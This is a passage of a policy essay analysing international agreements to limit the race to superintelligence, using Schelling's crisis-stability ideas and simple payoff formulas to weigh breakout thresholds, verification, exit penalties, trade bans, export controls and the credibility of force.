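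*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also concludes that imperfect verification can be enough, but for a different reason. It describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which a state breaks an agreement only if it doubts that the other will keep it. In Gan's model, by contrast, each country would prefer a successful secret breakout to cooperation. The two views differ mainly over how much winning is worth given the risk of catastrophe. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, if *U* is 1.5, a country certain to win is better off than under the agreement when the risk is 10 per cent, but not when it is 40 per cent. Governments that disagree about the risk could therefore disagree about whether the same treaty is worth breaking.

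### Whether it invites exit in a crisis

Schelling's darker prediction concerns a crisis, when a government may leave because it thinks that another is about to. The decision rule can show when this would happen. Suppose a government believes there is a probability *q* that its rival has started to break out. If it stays and the rival breaks out, it falls behind by the lead *L*. If it breaks out alone, it gains *L* but pays the cost *C*. If both do, neither leads, and nobody punishes anyone. Breaking out is then the better choice when

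*q > 1 − L/C*

Under coexistence with a cap, the lead is 1 and the cost is 5, so the government should break out only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival is breaking out. In a monopoly whose laboratory is about to close, the lead is 6 and the cost is 11, so the threshold falls to 45 per cent. On these numbers, ready capacity makes a crisis calmer, because a government that has it loses only a month by waiting for better evidence.

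The comparison reverses if that month is decisive. If AI is close to automating its own improvement, so that a one-month lead is worth four ordinary months, the threshold under the cap falls to 20 per cent. A rumour might be enough to reach it, and the laboratories are ready to act. A government whose program would take 18 months to restart has more time to discover that the rumour is false.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner takes everything, a country that sees its rival nearing artificial general intelligence may deploy an unsafe system of its own to avoid losing. Verification reassures both countries while that goal is distant, but near the end it can trigger such a deployment by showing the country that is behind how little time it has. The paper proposes combining verification with an arrangement for sharing the gains. A joint laboratory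 that gave every member its models would be such an arrangement, which is a reason to keep one even if national laboratories continue.

Schelling traced part of the danger to preparations that look like an attack. In 1914, countries prepared for war by taking the same steps they would take to start one, and governments found it dangerous to stop halfway. An AI laboratory that clears its chips for a large training run may be taking a precaution or starting a breakout, and inspectors would see the same thing either way. A cap set well below the dangerous level would help, because the first forbidden run would not yet be decisive and the other parties would have time to ask questions.

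Schelling's other remedy was to make weapons hard to destroy, so that a government could wait in a crisis without fear of losing them. The AI equivalent would be several data centres and protected copies of model weights. A country that had these could recover from sabotage, so it would not need to act first. But these measures also make it harder for inspectors to confirm that a country has no secret program.

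The parties could also agree in advance on what happens after a violation. Brookings (2012) argues that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need clear rules for how major powers might rearm if someone broke it. Schelling suggested an emergency agreement under which all sides would build small arsenals, with the inspectors still in place. An AI treaty could let the other members restart to a fixed level, under inspection, when one of them leaves. The remaining members would be less afraid of waiting, and the departing state would know its lead would be short. Under a monopoly, the members would have to keep enough staff and equipment to make the promise to restart believable.

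### Trade bans, export controls and force

In Forethought's plan, a state loses its good standing if it trains frontier models without permission or attacks members, including through cyberattacks. A state that leaves the project but does neither can therefore keep most of its trade. The penalty discourages states from leaving in order to race, which is what the other members fear, but lets them leave for other reasons.

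A state that loses its good standing faces the ban on AI-related trade and forfeits its promised share of newly valuable resources. If AI comes to run much of the world economy, these penalties would be severe for almost any country.

The United States could probably avoid the ban for as long as it remained a member. Forethought's draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52 per cent, enough to block it, and the draft does not bar a member from voting on its own case. If the United States left, the other members could impose the ban, but they would be cutting themselves off from the largest AI industry in the world. Their best option would be to cut off the supply of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, though this would work slowly because the United States would still have millions of chips.

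MIRI suggests export controls, sanctions and Protective Actions such as sabotage. It also suggests banning imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, arresting researchers who do forbidden work abroad, and paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to hire. An embargoed country's stock of chips would gradually shrink as chips wore out and became obsolete.

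These measures could be very effective against a country that depends on imported chips. MIRI points out that American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and a few Korean and American companies dominate the market for their memory. A coalition of the United States, China and their allies could cut almost any country off from AI chips, but it would lose much of that control if the United States or China left. China would also have less to lose from an embargo than the table assumes, since it already faces American export controls.

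Timing further weakens embargoes, because a superpower with a capped laboratory could finish a forbidden run within months, while an embargo takes years to reduce its supply of working chips. If its leaders expect a decisive lead before the shortages begin, they will give *T* little weight. A damaged reputation, the main penalty in Finke's agreement, might not deter them either. Finke notes that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, but that this is uncertain. A government that expected AI to make it self-sufficient would have less reason to care about its reputation with former partners.

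Force would work faster, but threats of force against a superpower are hard to believe. Schelling called halting the rearmament of a major country the "knottiest strategic problem" for an international force, and thought a nuclear threat for that purpose would have very little credibility. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI program. MIRI concedes that if other countries have their own hardware and are not certain they can stop a forbidden project, they may abandon the agreement and join the race. *F* is therefore likely to be small if the United States or China leaves, unless the other countries act before its program is complete. They have more time to act under a monopoly, because a program that has been shut down takes longer to rebuild.

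### Whether penalties discourage joining

Exit penalties can make a treaty less attractive to a government that has not yet signed it. If the government sees a 20 per cent chance that it will someday want to leave, an exit penalty of 15 reduces the value of joining by up to 3. It may still accept this reduction because the penalty also makes its rivals less likely to leave.

A penalty for leaving can discourage countries from joining if it applies only to members. Forethought's trade ban also applies to countries that stay out, so it gives them no reason to refuse membership. The same is true of MIRI's export controls and its threat of sabotage. But MIRI's requirement that countries surrender their chips before withdrawing applies only to members. A country with many chips could avoid that requirement by never signing, though it would risk the coalition's hostility. Yet MIRI considers it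 vital that the countries with very large numbers of chips join.

The leading country is the hardest to attract, with or without exit penalties. Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to join like the decision to stay, except that one side may start ahead. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, then racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and the agreement is worth 1. If the risk is 20 per cent, racing is worth 0.96, so the leader should join. When racing is worth more than the agreement, they suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make up the difference.

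In a joint laboratory, the likely concessions to the leader are votes, profits and data centres. Votes could let it block penalties against itself, and data centres would increase what it could keep if it left. A larger share of the profits would be safer for the other members, since the leader would lose it by leaving.
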